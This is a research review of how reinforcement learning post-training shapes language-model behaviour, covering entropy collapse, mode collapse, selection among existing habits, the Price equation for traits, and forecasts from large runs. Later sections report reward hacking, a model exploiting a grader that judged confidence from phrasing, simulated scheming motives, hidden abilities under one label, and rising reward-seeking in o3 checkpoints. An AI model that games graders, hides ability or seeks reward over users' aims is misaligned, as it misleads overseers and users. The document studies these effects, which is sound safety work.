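*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed limits with adaptive ones. Before each update, it raises the limits in small steps until successes supply a chosen share of the total weight. Raising the upper limit includes more successes, and raising the lower one excludes more penalties. The method is for training on answers from older versions of the model, where Xi and colleagues found that failures dominated the updates. Entropy stayed stable, and the method beat both GRPO and a fixed higher upper limit at every level of staleness tested. Their 7-billion-parameter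 model scored 70.8% on AIME 2024.

BAPO raises entropy even though it gives successes more influence, which on Jin and colleagues' account should speed up collapse. This is consistent with the four cases, because the extra successes BAPO admits are mostly unlikely tokens, and so are the failures it blocks. Both changes raise entropy, whereas giving every success more weight would also reinforce the likely tokens.

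Cui and colleagues targeted individual tokens more directly with two methods. Clip-Cov drops the updates of a few tokens that contribute most to the covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to such tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's guide to running these methods in a training library, gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO | Higher upper limit | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
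|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 47.2% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

Other teams saw smaller benefits on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hao and colleagues measured gains over GRPO of 1.5 points with Clip-Cov and 0.2 with KL-Cov. Jin and colleagues found that Clip-Cov matched GRPO's accuracy and KL-Cov fell below it, although Clip-Cov had the highest pass@64 of the methods they tested, at 75.8%. Neither team tested a 32-billion-parameter model, the size at which Cui and colleagues had found the largest gains.

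### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties both counteract collapse, but when two answers earn the same reward, the bonus favours an even split between them, while the penalty favours the reference model's split.

The difference between an entropy bonus and a KL penalty matters when the better answer starts out rare. Suppose answer A earns 0.2 more than answer B on average and the bonus or penalty has a weight of 0.1. With an entropy bonus, the best policy chooses A with odds of e^(0.2/0.1), or 88% of the time. With a KL penalty, those odds are multiplied by the reference model's own odds, so if the reference chose A only 10% of the time, the best policy chooses it 45% of the time. The penalty can thus preserve a poor initial habit. However, it doesn't promote nonsense tokens to which the reference gave very low probability, whereas the bonus favours every unlikely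 token. At a weight of 0.001, closer to what Jin and colleagues used for their fixed bonuses, either term would matter in this example only if the rewards were almost equal.

Fixed entropy bonuses are hard to tune. Jin and colleagues say a large weight makes entropy shoot up and a small one has no effect. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) calls the choice "notoriously brittle". Hao and colleagues tried three weights, and the best averaged 44.5%, compared with 44.2% for plain GRPO. An adaptive bonus switches on only when entropy falls below a target, but then the target needs tuning. Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus reached 45.4% accuracy with the target set to the model's initial entropy and 43.1% with a target of 0.2.

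The DAPO team dropped the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Many later experiments, including those of Hao and colleagues, also omit it.

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties do little to recover a behaviour that has almost disappeared. With two actions, an entropy bonus's push on the rarer action's score is more than 10,000 times weaker when that action has a probability of one in a million than when it has a probability of 10%. The push from a KL penalty also weakens roughly in proportion to the probability, so both work better if they are present from the start.

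### Losing solutions or losing mistakes

Average token entropy is a poor measure of how many different solutions a model can produce. Suppose a model writes 1,000-token solutions, chooses between two methods with equal probability at one token, and is certain of every other token. Its average token entropy is about 0.0007, lower than in any of Jin and colleagues' runs, yet it still uses both methods. Another model that uses only one method could have much higher entropy because it words that method in many ways.

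Yu and colleagues propose a definition that avoids this problem. They group a model's correct, validly reasoned answers to a problem by core strategy and call each group a mode. If q(z) is the share of these answers that use mode z, the effective number of modes is

N = e^(−Σ q(z) ln q(z)).

Correct-solution mode collapse occurs when training concentrates a model's valid answers on a substantially smaller effective number of modes, N, and strategies that the original model used with non-negligible probability become less likely. Dividing N after training by N before training gives the fraction of modes retained.

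Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and divides its valid solutions equally among four methods, so N = 4. If training raises its success rate to 80% and the four methods keep equal shares, N is still 4, and the model has improved without losing diversity. If the success rate rises to the same 80% but one method accounts for 97% of the valid solutions and the others for 1% each, N falls to about 1.2, or 30% of its original value. The definition also excludes more uniform wording within a method and the loss of answers that reach the right result by invalid reasoning, both of which lower entropy.

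Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with six algorithms. Wrong answers had higher average token entropy than correct ones in every comparison they displayed, including comparisons of answers to the same questions. Average entropy can therefore fall simply because a model answers more questions correctly. For example, if wrong answers average 0.6 and correct ones 0.3, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.48 to 0.36, with no loss of variety among the correct answers.

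All the trained models that could be assessed had narrowed, but not by much. The 3-billion-parameter models retained 84–99.9% of their effective modes and the 7-billion-parameter models retained 86–96%. Models that retained more modes had higher pass@64, although there were only six trained models at the smaller size and five at the larger. Ranking the models by accuracy gave a different order. Models trained with GTPO, an algorithm that drove entropy almost to zero early in training, retained the fewest modes at both sizes. Yet the larger model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36% to 71% with GTPO, while its pass@64 fell from 94.8% to 89.6%.

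In that run, entropy, diversity and accuracy only partly moved together. Jin and colleagues found that entropy and the diversity of answers rose and fell together during training, but when FADE's developers compared methods, higher entropy tended, if anything, to go with less diversity. Entropy is probably more useful for comparing stages of one run than for ranking algorithms. Yu and colleagues' measure is closer to what matters for lock-in, but it depends on another model to classify answers as valid or invalid, and they trained each model only once.

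A model can also get stuck because nearly all its answers fail, a problem that neither low entropy nor lost modes would describe well. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs with Clip-Cov, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and stayed near zero. The answers ran on to the length limit, and almost none contained a final result in the required form. Most groups therefore provided no contrast between successful and failed answers to learn from.

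### Tiny probabilities and finite samples

A softmax policy with finite scores gives every token a positive probability, so a collapsed language model is not strictly in an absorbing state. Yu and colleagues account for this in their definition, which concerns the concentration of probability rather than the complete removal of a strategy.

Training can directly reinforce only what the model samples. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of using a method on a given problem and writes eight answers each time the problem comes up, the method appears about once every 1,250 times. Until it appears, only side effects of other updates can make it more likely.

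*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* sets a warning threshold at a success rate of 8.3% for groups of eight answers. At that rate, half of all groups contain no correct answer and so produce no update under GRPO. The experiments applied reinforcement learning to models that had first imitated worked examples for different lengths of time. The longest-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B fell below the threshold. As the imitation phase grew longer, the model's best pass@10 after reinforcement learning dropped from 80.6% to 48.1%. Every version of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B stayed well above the threshold and improved.

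Sampling settings can turn a small probability into zero. Yu and colleagues generated their training answers with a common rule that keeps only the most likely tokens needed to cover 95% of the probability. Once a single token passes 95%, the model cannot sample an alternative at that position unless a penalty on that token, or an update made elsewhere, brings it back below 95%.

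## Experiments on which behaviour reinforcement learning amplifies

A model can reinforce only what it samples, so the habits it has when training begins should influence which habits it ends with. In July 2026 Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published simulations of how much the starting point matters. The simulated learner is a softmax policy with three actions and a separate score for each. On average, an update changes the score of action i by

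α·π_i·(r_i − average reward),

where π_i is the action's probability and r_i its reward. An action's score therefore rises faster if the action earns more, but also if the learner already chooses it often.

### Two behaviours that earn the same

In the first simulation, two actions earn the same reward and the third earns less. The two better actions always have equal advantages, but the more common one gets the larger update. Suppose A and B always succeed, C always fails, and their starting probabilities are 6%, 4% and 90%. The table shows the average path as C disappears. The step size affects how long this takes but not the shares.

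| Share of C | Share of A | Share of B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 4% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 34.6% | 15.4% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 73.5% | 16.5% | 4.4 |
| 1% | 91.5% | 7.5% | 12 |

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that on this path the ratio of A's share to B's always rises as long as some worse action remains. They track v = e^(−score) for each action, and the ratio equals v_B/v_A. Both values shrink while the difference between them stays constant, so the ratio grows.

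They leave open whether B disappears completely. In their model it does. The average updates to the scores add up to zero, which keeps their total fixed. C's score falls without limit, so the score of A or B must rise without limit, and its v must go to zero. This must be v_A, because v_B can never fall below its fixed distance from v_A. B's share then shrinks to zero, but only about as fast as one over the square root of the number of updates.

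Reward-inaction gives the more common action no such advantage. On average, equally successful actions keep their original ratio, and only noise can eliminate one of them. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that the natural gradient also follows the replicator equation, so from the same start it would finish at 60% A and 40% B on average. How strongly a learner favours its more common actions therefore depends on the update rule as well as the reward.

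This is permanent lock-in, although it does not reduce the reward. Once C no longer appears in the samples, every answer earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and group-relative training no longer changes the split between A and B.

Geodesic applies the same model to motives. Its simulated AI has an ineffective pattern of thought, an aligned one and a misaligned one. The aligned and misaligned patterns do equally well on the training tasks, but only the aligned one does well elsewhere. Three runs with different starting mixtures looked identical in training, but only the one that started with more of the aligned pattern behaved well on other tasks. The simulation assumes that motives compete in the same way as actions, which is the point in doubt. Geodesic also suggests a possible exception. A scheming motive that sometimes leads the AI to defect during training would earn slightly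 less reward, and could lose to an honest motive that started out much rarer.

### When the unintended behaviour earns more

In another simulation, honest work gets an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while a hack always gets 1. The model adopts the hack if the two start out equally common, but if the hack starts out rare enough, the model adopts honest work first and switches to the hack later.

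The hack can take a very long time to overtake honest work. Suppose the learner starts with 9% honest work, 1% hacks and 90% failures, and the step size is 0.1. On the average path, honest work reaches 80% after about 130 updates and later passes 99%, while the hack shrinks to about 0.3%. The hack still overtakes honest work after about 18,000 updates. If the hack starts at 0.1% and honest work at 9.9%, overtaking takes nearly three million updates, more than 150 times as long. The delay grows faster than the hack's rarity because honest work also has more time to push the hack down.

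The equations always lead eventually to the action with the highest reward, so honest work is not permanently locked in here, however favourable the start. A designer who plans to stop after a few thousand updates might never see the hack, though it might appear if the same run were extended.

The average of 0.8 also combines two kinds of task. On tasks the model can solve, honest work and the hack earn the same reward, while on the rest only the hack earns anything. A model that could tell which tasks it can solve might work honestly on those and hack the others. Geodesic's model has a single task, and the group lists training on several tasks as an open problem.

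### What small samples add

Real training estimates the average update from a few sampled answers. Geodesic simulated this with RLOO. Runs that started with two equally rewarded actions at equal probability ended with quite different mixtures, depending on which action the learner sampled early. The final mixtures varied less with larger groups of answers and smaller update steps.

With unequal rewards, the average path from some starting points stayed with honest work for the whole simulation, but a few sampled runs drew the hack early by chance and learned it. Chance can also keep the hack from being learned for a while. When the hack has a probability of 0.3%, only about one in 40 groups of eight answers contains it, and the other groups cannot reinforce it directly.

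Repeated training runs of the same language model can produce very different behaviour. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, mostly questions about the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The trained models ranged from one that claimed human-like feelings to one that produced strings of hyphenated words. The experiment is only loosely comparable with Geodesic's simulations because the reward changed along with the model, so a small early difference could alter what the model rewarded next. Zhong also used two versions of the reward question, with 30 runs each, and describes the work as mostly a toy project.

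### Selecting a policy the model already has

Barzdukas and colleagues tested selection in language models by training a model to have competing behaviours. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each of a set of multiple-choice science questions. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After training on 1,500 examples, the model introduced itself as each character about half the time.

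The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded only for correct answers. It learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to 0% under label B, although the questions were the same. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The original Gemma model had scored 65% on these questions, so training had recovered most of its ability under one label and hidden it under the other.

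The fall to zero depends on the experiment's design, in which neither character answers under both labels. Any training that selects Alice must therefore also select refusal under label B. A third character who answered everything would have earned as much reward as Alice, and by the equal-reward argument, how common it became would have depended on how common it was at the start. The experiment shows that reward on one set of tasks can suppress an ability on another, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary models.

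The effect did appear in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the labels. It also appeared in a version with 20 characters, each answering under three of six labels, where training on three labels selected the one character that answered under all three. The characters separated less cleanly when they differed in the language they reasoned in. After training under label B, where the Chinese-reasoning character answers, the model sometimes went back to English under label A and occasionally answered correctly.

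Another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues comes closer to the case of equal rewards. They labelled the questions with years and built three policies that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. These policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples, respectively. Training on 2025 questions rewards the second and third policies equally. The second rose to 81% of answers, leaving at most 19% for the third, so their ratio grew from about three to one in the examples to at least four to one. The theorem predicts such an increase, but one ratio in an artificial model is weak evidence for it.

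Training on 2026 questions then raised the third policy to 96%. This minority policy had declined for reasons unrelated to its performance, and it recovered when the reward began to favour it. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout because no policy answered them and no training covered them.

### One format or several

A more natural test uses habits that come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained its own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on general mathematical text and varying amounts of several question-and-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning then amplified one of the styles in the mixture, while use of the others collapsed. Training on easy problems from GSM8K also improved results on the harder MATH problems and, to a lesser extent,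 on AIME, so the models became more skilled even as their range of styles narrowed.

One explanation for a collapse across many problems is that answers share network weights. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which the change in an answer's probability is

step size × the answer's probability × f + noise.

This resembles the replicator equation, except that f is a sum over the model's answers to all the prompts in training. How much each answer contributes depends mainly on its probability, its advantage and how strongly an update on it moves the first answer. A style can therefore spread to a problem where it has never succeeded if it succeeded on similar problems. Suppose code works best on two thirds of the problems and prose on the rest. If updates carry over strongly between the two groups, the model may end up using code for everything. If they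 carry over weakly, it can keep using code for the first group and prose for the second.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), a case of the second kind, reinforcement learning matched different problems to different strategies from the pretraining data, so it did not have to converge on one. The paper also finds that choosing among existing strategies sometimes contributed more to performance than improving them. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) study whether training can also combine simple skills into strategies the pretrained model lacked, using an artificial grammar where they know the pretraining distribution exactly. Selection explains well what happens to habits a model already has, but it can't explain a strategy that was absent at the start.

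### Rewards that carry no information

If training mainly amplifies existing habits, even rewards unrelated to correctness might amplify them. Shao and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were accurate. The share of answers in which the model wrote its reasoning as program code also rose, from 65% to over 90%, although it could not run the code.

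Random rewards cannot favour one answer over another on average. Subtracting the group mean gives every answer an expected advantage of zero, whatever its correctness or style. Without some other bias, the updates should produce only random drift.

Shao and colleagues attribute the bias to clipping. Because the upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens, random updates can raise the probability of common tokens more freely. When they removed clipping, the consistent gain disappeared. The lower limit has the opposite effect, so the net result depends on which limit the updates hit more often.

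On this account, a random reward helps only if the habit it strengthens is useful. Qwen2.5-Math already had a useful habit of reasoning in code. Llama and OLMo models lacked such a habit and often gained little or nothing from the same treatment. Memorised test problems may also have contributed to Qwen's gains, but Wu and colleagues' results on logic puzzles suggest that memorisation does not fully explain them.

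### The Price equation for traits

A trait is any measurable property of a model's outputs, such as the length of an answer, its language, or its agreement with the user, whether or not the reward refers to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) adapts George Price's 1970 equation for how natural selection shifts a population's average for a trait between generations.

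Give each output a trait score s, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. An output that becomes 10% more likely has ω = 1.1. Weighted by the old probabilities, the average of ω is 1, because the new probabilities still add up to 1. The average trait score after the update is the old average of ω·s. So

change in trait = average of ω·s − average of s
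= average of ω·s − (average of ω) × (average of s)
= covariance of ω and s.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 80% of the correct answers but only 40% of the wrong ones agree with the user, so 60% of all answers agree. If an update makes every correct answer 10% more likely and every wrong one 10% less likely, agreement rises to 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 62%. This rise of 0.02 equals the covariance between agreement and the relative change in an answer's probability, and it occurs even though the reward was not based on agreement.

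For a trait that each output either has or lacks, the covariance takes a familiar form. If a share q of the outputs have the trait,

change in q = q(1 − q) × (average ω with the trait − average ω without it).

When the trait is "chooses A", q is the automaton's x. For reward-inaction, the expected difference in the last bracket is then α(p_A − p_B), which gives the formula for the automaton's average movement. The factor q(1 − q) also shows why lost traits are hard to recover. It is zero when no output has the trait or every output does, so reweighting the outputs cannot change how common the trait is.

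The equation needs a second term when researchers measure a trait inside the network, for example as activity along a certain direction, because an update may change that activity even when the output stays the same. This term is the average change in s, weighted by ω. It is zero for traits that depend only on the text, since the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

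Soubki and colleagues say that a trait "hitchhikes" when training makes it more or less common even though the reward does not target it. They first demonstrated this with a simulated policy that had 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and a trait that did not affect the reward but was more or less common among high-quality actions. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

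A trait can spread without being correlated with reward. In the example with A at 6% and B at 4%, both actions earn the same reward, yet ω is higher for A because the ordinary softmax gradient reinforces common actions more strongly. A trait that A has and B lacks would therefore spread.

### Training with misleading hints

Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic problems. The prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested. In different runs this hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and control runs had no hint. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, and for each update the model answered 16 new questions eight times each.

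To measure how far the model followed hints, the researchers showed it 512 test questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint. They calculated how much more often it picked a wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer than when the hint suggested the other one. This excludes cases where the model makes the same mistake whichever hint it sees.

| Hints correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
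|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The runs with no hints reached 99% accuracy on the test questions without hints, so this small model could learn the arithmetic almost perfectly. A model that always follows hints that are right half the time can earn only half of the possible reward, so the run at 50% settled on a much worse behaviour than it could have learned. This looks like the wrong lock-in of the two-action learner, which also happened in only some of the runs with the same settings. The likely cause is a race of the kind that Bottman and Oblomkov studied. Copying the hint earns reward from the first update, while arithmetic earns reward only after the model has become good at it. It is unknown whether the model would have stopped copying hints with more than 100 updates, and three runs per setting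 give only a rough idea of the risk.

Following hints is less clearly a hitchhiking trait. Soubki and colleagues compare hitchhikers to the widowbird's long tail, which can accompany fitness without causing it, but copying a correct hint does cause the model to earn a reward. At 50% accuracy or more, the habit is itself a rewarding strategy, so the reward selects it directly. The simulated policy is a better example of a trait that accompanies success without causing it.

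Averaged over the three runs in each setting, the sum of the estimated covariances came within 0.016 of the measured change in hint-following. Because the Price equation is an identity, this agreement mainly confirms that a few sampled answers are enough to estimate its terms. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a method of accounting. Computing ω requires the model from after the update, so the equation can be used only to attribute past changes, not to forecast new ones.

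They also tracked traits inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it trained on GSM8K. The traits were features identified by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They chose 15: five associated with correct answers before training, five with wrong answers and five with no clear relation to either. They trained only the layers after the point of measurement, so that the same text always produced the same feature activity. Features associated with correct answers generally became more active and those associated with wrong answers less active, mostly within the first three to five of 20 updates. Accuracy on the training problems kept improving after that. Changes in traits can therefore be largely over while the reward is still rising, which is a reason to measure them from the start of a run.

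One remedy the researchers propose but did not test is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to how strongly an answer shows an undesirable trait. This would require a reliable way to score the trait, and would work only while the model still samples some successful answers without it.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

The Price equation measures how much a trait changed but does not identify what in the training favoured it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this gap with a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the team tested it on several training pipelines and models. The team hopes that developers who know which pressure produces a misaligned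 trait can remove the cause instead of suppressing the symptom.

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, meaning types of task that each have their own way of scoring answers. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the scoring process will reward and acts on that, as some versions of OpenAI's o3 have done.

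A rough calculation shows why the variety of environments could matter. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 updates and divides them equally among the environments. A local trick improves only through updates in its own environment, while a general strategy also gains a tenth as much from each update in another environment as from one in its own.

| Environments | Updates that improve each local trick | Equivalent updates for the general strategy in each environment |
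|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 190 |
| 100 | 10 | 109 |

The general strategy and the trick get equal practice with one environment, but with 100 the general strategy gets about eleven times as much practice as each trick. The prediction depends on how well each kind of strategy transfers, because variety would not favour either if the tricks transferred as well as the general strategy.

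An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, worked through a more detailed version with a toy model that sorts every answer into reward-seeking or not. In each environment, the two kinds of answer have separate success rates, and each rate improves in proportion to how often the model gives that kind of answer. Both can reach a perfect score, so the outcome depends on which gets there first. In a single environment, reward-seeking can get there first because it starts with a higher success rate or improves faster.

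When the environments are all alike, adding more of them changes the equations only by making learning faster, because learning carries over between environments. If reward-seeking starts out more skilled than the local tricks and transfers at least as well, it takes over above a critical number of environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the higher that number, and the relation is nearly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Reward-seeking still grew with variety in simulations where environments differed in difficulty and similarity. This model assumes training continues until nothing changes, whereas the prediction from Trait Selection Decomposition assumes a fixed amount of computation.

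*Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without reward-seeking does not help a model do the task through reward-seeking, although a model that has learned arithmetic could presumably use it either way. The essay notes that sharing such skills would make reward-seeking easier to reach. Readers raised objections that point the other way. If reward-seeking depends on the local skill in every environment, it adds overhead without much extra reward, and the model might do better to improve the local skill. Drives specific to one context could also make the best strategies there easier to find. Another reader pointed out that arithmetic generalises well too, so an advantage for general strategies favours honest general skills as much as attention to the grader.

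In new situations, a reward-seeker might act deceptively, or it might behave well by doing what a good grader would want. The essay proposes testing its theory on language models trained to start with a measurable tendency to seek reward. Experimenters would first train each model in a single environment, to measure how fast the tendency grows and how much of it carries over, and then in several at once. If the theory is right, the tendency should need a smaller initial boost to take over as the number of environments increases.

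## Records from large training runs

Training a frontier model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, so developers usually don't repeat a run with one setting changed to see what that setting did. Instead, they have records from a single run, such as saved versions of the model, reward curves and examples of its answers. These records can show that a behaviour became more common. On their own they can't show that the reward was responsible, because the training problems, the graders and the model's general ability often changed over the same weeks. The records are stronger evidence if the developers predicted the change, or if they also tracked something that the suspected cause should not have affected.

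### Forecasting behaviours from the starting model

The AI company Reflection trained Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters, first to imitate worked examples and then with reinforcement learning using GRPO. The team tried to predict how common a behaviour would be at the end of the second stage using only the model from the start of that stage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains the method.

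Suppose a behaviour appears in a share q of the answers, and those answers have an average advantage Ā. Each batch then raises the behaviour's score by

κη·q·Ā,

where κη is a single constant that stands for the learning rate and the rest of the training recipe. Let g be the gap between the average reward of answers with the behaviour and that of all other answers, measured in standard deviations within a group. Because the advantages in a group average zero, answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of g(1 − q) and the others have −gq. The behaviour's score therefore rises by κη·g·q(1 − q), the score of the alternatives falls by the same amount, and

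change in the behaviour's log-odds = 2κη·g·q(1 − q).

This is the equation for a two-action softmax learner, with 2κηg in place of α(p_A − p_B). Reflection's team calls it a replicator-type equation, although the replicator equation itself would change the log-odds at a constant rate. The behaviour becomes more common when g is positive, becomes less common when g is negative, and stays about as common when g is near zero.

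As with any softmax learner, change is slow while a behaviour is rare. For the same g, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 10%. Suppression also slows, so reducing an unwanted behaviour from 10% of answers to 1% takes about seven times as long as reducing it from 50% to 10%.

The team measured q and g from a few dozen scored groups before reinforcement learning began. It fitted κη on one completed run and reused the value for the others. By the same reasoning, the reward should climb at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within a group. With rewards of 1 and 0, that deviation is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time.

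Across 318 training runs, the equation's forecasts of the gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler forecast, based only on the best result the starting model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. The squares of these correlations show that the equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in the gains and the simpler forecast for about 21%. A correlation doesn't show whether the forecasts were the right size, since forecasts that were always twice the actual gains would still correlate perfectly. All the runs came from one team's work on one model.

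The team claims less about behaviours. It says the equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions, but it gives no figure for how often the prediction was right.

Developers disagree about how much reinforcement learning changes behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of the Gemini models' safety properties to pretraining and imitation, and warns against extending the finding to other model families. Reflection's team agrees that the model's behaviour after imitation is a useful guide, but found that reinforcement learning could dramatically change how often a behaviour occurs. Both findings could be right if most of Gemini's safety properties had little effect on its reward, because the equation predicts that such properties do not change.

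During Beam's development, the team rewrote some of the reasoning examples for the imitation stage to make them shorter and less formulaic. The new starting model scored the same as the old one on conversational quality but improved much faster under an identical reinforcement learning recipe. A forecast based on the starting score alone would have missed this difference. The new model's answers may have varied more in quality, which the equation would take into account, or they may have differed in some way that the equation leaves out.

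### Changing the reward to suppress a habit

A designer can use the equation to test a new reward before training on it. The team scored answers from the starting model with the proposed reward and checked whether g was positive for any unwanted behaviour. If it was, the team filtered the data or changed the reward until g became negative. The team used this method against heavily templated answers and unnecessary formatting, and both declined.

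This is better evidence than an explanation found after the run, but it covers only behaviours that the starting model shows. For example, a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers has about a 73% chance of not appearing in a sample of 40 groups of eight answers. The gap g can also change during training as other behaviours appear and disappear, but the forecast holds it at its initial value.

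Some of Beam's training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training on them, the model also began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The team added two graders to the reward for conversational quality. One penalised padding such as needless follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding an answer, for instance by asking for clarification. The habit had spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it, but it was not locked in, because penalising it in conversations made it less frequent.

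The team had the opposite problem with "I don't know". The starting model almost never said it, so reinforcement learning had little to reinforce. The team added an imitation stage using about two thirds abstentions and one third correct answers. It then rewarded correct answers with 1, abstentions with 0.5 and wrong answers with 0, which sets the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being correct. It also discarded questions for which all 16 sampled answers earned the same reward.

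Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed roughly stable. Before this training, the model gave wrong answers after long reasoning to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained after brief reasoning. Afterwards, the figure was 12%. Bottman and Oblomkov's much smaller models instead tended to answer every question or none. Beam's result might be due to its size, the choice of questions, or the small share of the training mixture these questions made up (about 3%). No runs varied these factors one at a time, so their effects can't be separated.

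An earlier version of the reward had five levels and gave more credit for confident correct answers than for hedged ones. The model learned to exploit the grader, which judged confidence from phrasing, and the team switched to three levels.

### Entropy over a four-week run

Reflection trained Beam's reasoning and coding abilities in a separate four-week run that produced more than 100 million answers. The team tracked the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model sampled, which approximates its entropy. This average rose from 0.37 to 0.50, so one of the largest published runs appears to show no entropy collapse.

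The average combines two opposite trends. For tokens in the model's reasoning, the figure rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.69. For tokens in its final answers, it fell from 0.25 to 0.06, so the answers became much more predictable. If every token belongs to one of these groups, the averages imply that reasoning grew from about 32% of the tokens to about 70%. Had the proportion stayed at 32%, the overall figure would have fallen to about 0.26. The rise in the average therefore came mostly from reasoning becoming longer relative to the answer.

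The fall may be harmless, because once a model has reasoned its way to a solution, its next words should be fairly predictable. The fall could also partly reflect the training tasks, since the team changed their mixture five times and coding tasks may call for more predictable answers than mathematics.

### Reward-seeking in o3

Some changes don't show up in a model's answers. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a coding model that sees it could hard-code the expected test results, reasons that a grader would probably notice, and solves the task properly. The model is reward-seeking, because it acts on its beliefs about the grader, but it is not reward hacking. It gives the same answer and gets the same reward as a model that never thought about graders, so the reward cannot reinforce one way of reasoning more than the other.

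*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The team, which was from Apollo Research and OpenAI and included Meinke, changed a model's beliefs about its grader and checked whether its behaviour followed.

The researchers began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. They wrote thousands of artificial memos, articles and papers about a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and trained one copy of the model on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy writes comprehensions much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

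The documents need to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and the users'. In earlier trials, they described only one party's preferences, and models inferred that the other parties shared them. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party in every case. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version appeared slightly more inclined to please graders than users. They attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing lean towards graders.

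They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for every combination of six pairs of parties, three matters of style and two directions.

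Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favoured the grader more over each of the other parties, while preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. Those three-way preferences serve as a substitute for the missing comparison run, because a general increase in obedience to whatever the documents described should have changed them too. The substitute is imperfect because a model with no preference between users and European law would show no gap however well it had absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately and found none that adequately explained the trend.

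The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two other sets, one of them ordinary programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. The models may have recalled the artificial documents less often on those two sets.

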